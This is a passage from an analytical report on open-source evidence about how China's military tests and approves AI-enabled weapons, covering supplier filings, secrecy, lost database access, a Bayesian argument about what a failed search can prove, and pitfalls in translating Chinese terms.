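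The most important gap is in the last row. Nothing in the reply indicates that the R901 does more than carry out a remote operator's commands. The documents about it are therefore some evidence of how the PLA buys robots, but not of how the PLA tests learned behaviour.

Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle, in February 2025 and said it could carry out combat-support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour. The P60 runs on a DeepSeek model, but it's unclear which of its functions depend on the model. Reuters reported no order, test unit or approval for the vehicle, and how widely China has deployed such systems is a state secret. Norinco did post a video of a trial in which another vehicle, the tracked VU-T10, fired a 30 mm cannon, but it gave no results, according to Mandal in *China's Norinco conducts VU-T10 UGV trials*. The VU-T10 also comes with a remote control station, so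 a person may have decided to fire.

Better records may well be public. China has many listed defence suppliers, and their prospectuses and replies to regulators, which are long and mostly untranslated, are probably a better place to look than parades. A filing that mentioned configuration qualification for a named recogniser, with a date and a test unit, would be stronger evidence than anything about the R901.

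### Secrecy and shrinking access

Even a company that has to answer a regulator can withhold a great deal. Jingpin's reply replaces the names of its military customers with codes. Customers responsible for 38% of its 2023 revenue couldn't confirm their purchases to the auditors in writing, for reasons such as secrecy, so the auditors checked contracts, invoices and inspection certificates instead. Some customers, including the People's Armed Police, wouldn't let anyone count the goods they held, according to a later page of the reply (China Securities Journal, 2024). Outside analysts are therefore unlikely to see the robots' test reports.

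Chinese institutions also review defence-related papers for secrets before publication, and the work closest to a fielded weapon is the most likely to fail the review. The open literature will therefore over-represent early ideas relative to finished test methods, and an outsider who reads only this literature may think that Chinese testing is less advanced than it is. Authors also have reasons to leave out embarrassing failures, which has the opposite effect, and nobody outside knows which effect is larger.

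In 2023 CNKI, China's largest database of academic papers, suspended many foreign subscribers' access to parts of its collection, including theses and conference papers. Losing the theses is serious because students often describe sample sizes and failed attempts that short articles leave out. The suspension also makes trends hard to interpret. If an analyst finds half as many papers on testing swarms in 2025 as in 2022, the drop may be due to declining interest among researchers, new secrecy around the subject, or the loss of access.

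All this limits what an unsuccessful search can prove. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the PLA has approved at least one weapon with a learned component, and then looks for a public record of it and finds none. If an approval had an 80% chance of leaving a record that the analyst would find, the estimate should fall to 17%:

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 0.17

If an approval had only a 5% chance of appearing in open sources, finding no report of one should lower the estimated probability that the PLA has approved such a weapon only from 50% to 49%. For Chinese weapons, 5% is surely closer to the truth, so the lack of a report is very weak evidence that the PLA hasn't approved one, and equally weak evidence of a secret programme.

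Nouwens suggests getting around the secrecy by using how well Chinese civilian software makes similar decisions as a rough guide to the PLA's progress towards AI-enabled command. This could work for capability but not for certification, because a military reviewer might reject a good system or approve a bad one.

### Mistranslation and selective reading

The Chinese word 自主 can mean "autonomous", but it can also mean "independent", as in made without foreign help. Jingpin's annual report describes its technology as mostly the product of 自主研发, meaning that the company did the research itself. A careless translator would write "autonomous research and development", which a keyword search would count as evidence of autonomy. The word 无人 ("unmanned") causes similar trouble because it doesn't specify who or what is in control.

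Terms for testing are just as hard to translate. English-language reports on the 2022 regulation used both "experiment, assessment" and "test and appraisal" for its subject, so a search for one phrase would miss reports that used only the other. Configuration qualification (状态鉴定) can be translated as "status appraisal" or "state identification", neither of which sounds like a decision about a weapon. "Passed military inspection", by contrast, makes a delivery check sound much more important than it is. Kania recommended in 2020 that the US government pay for far more translation of Chinese technical writing. Machine translation has since made this much cheaper, but someone still has to know which of the two meanings of 自主 the author intended.

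Readers also choose evidence that suits them. Someone alarmed by China can cite the Norinco video, the parade and the vehicles in Tibet, while someone dismissive can cite the jerky tank and the long list of problems that Bresnick collected from Chinese journals. Kania warned that Chinese secrecy encourages American planners to assume the worst, and that Chinese writers tend to exaggerate American abilities. Chinese state media may also mislead foreigners on purpose. Takshashila Institution's *What’s so Intelligent About China’s Warfare?* (January 2026) described a gap between what the PLA had demonstrated and the inflated expectations for its military AI. A fair reader would discount both sales claims from air shows and complaints from researchers who hope to write the missing standards.

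The PLA's lack of combat experience is perhaps the fact that readers overinterpret most. Bresnick and Frank O'Donnell, of the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, both told Desmarais that China's AI-assisted weapons have not faced a real conflict and depend on simulations, which they think makes the weapons less realistic than American ones. That is a good reason to doubt how well the weapons would perform, but it isn't evidence that they skipped formal testing, since a weapon can pass every stage of test and appraisal without ever going to war. War would, however, give outsiders evidence they can't get in peacetime, such as wreckage to examine and failures that censors couldn't hide.
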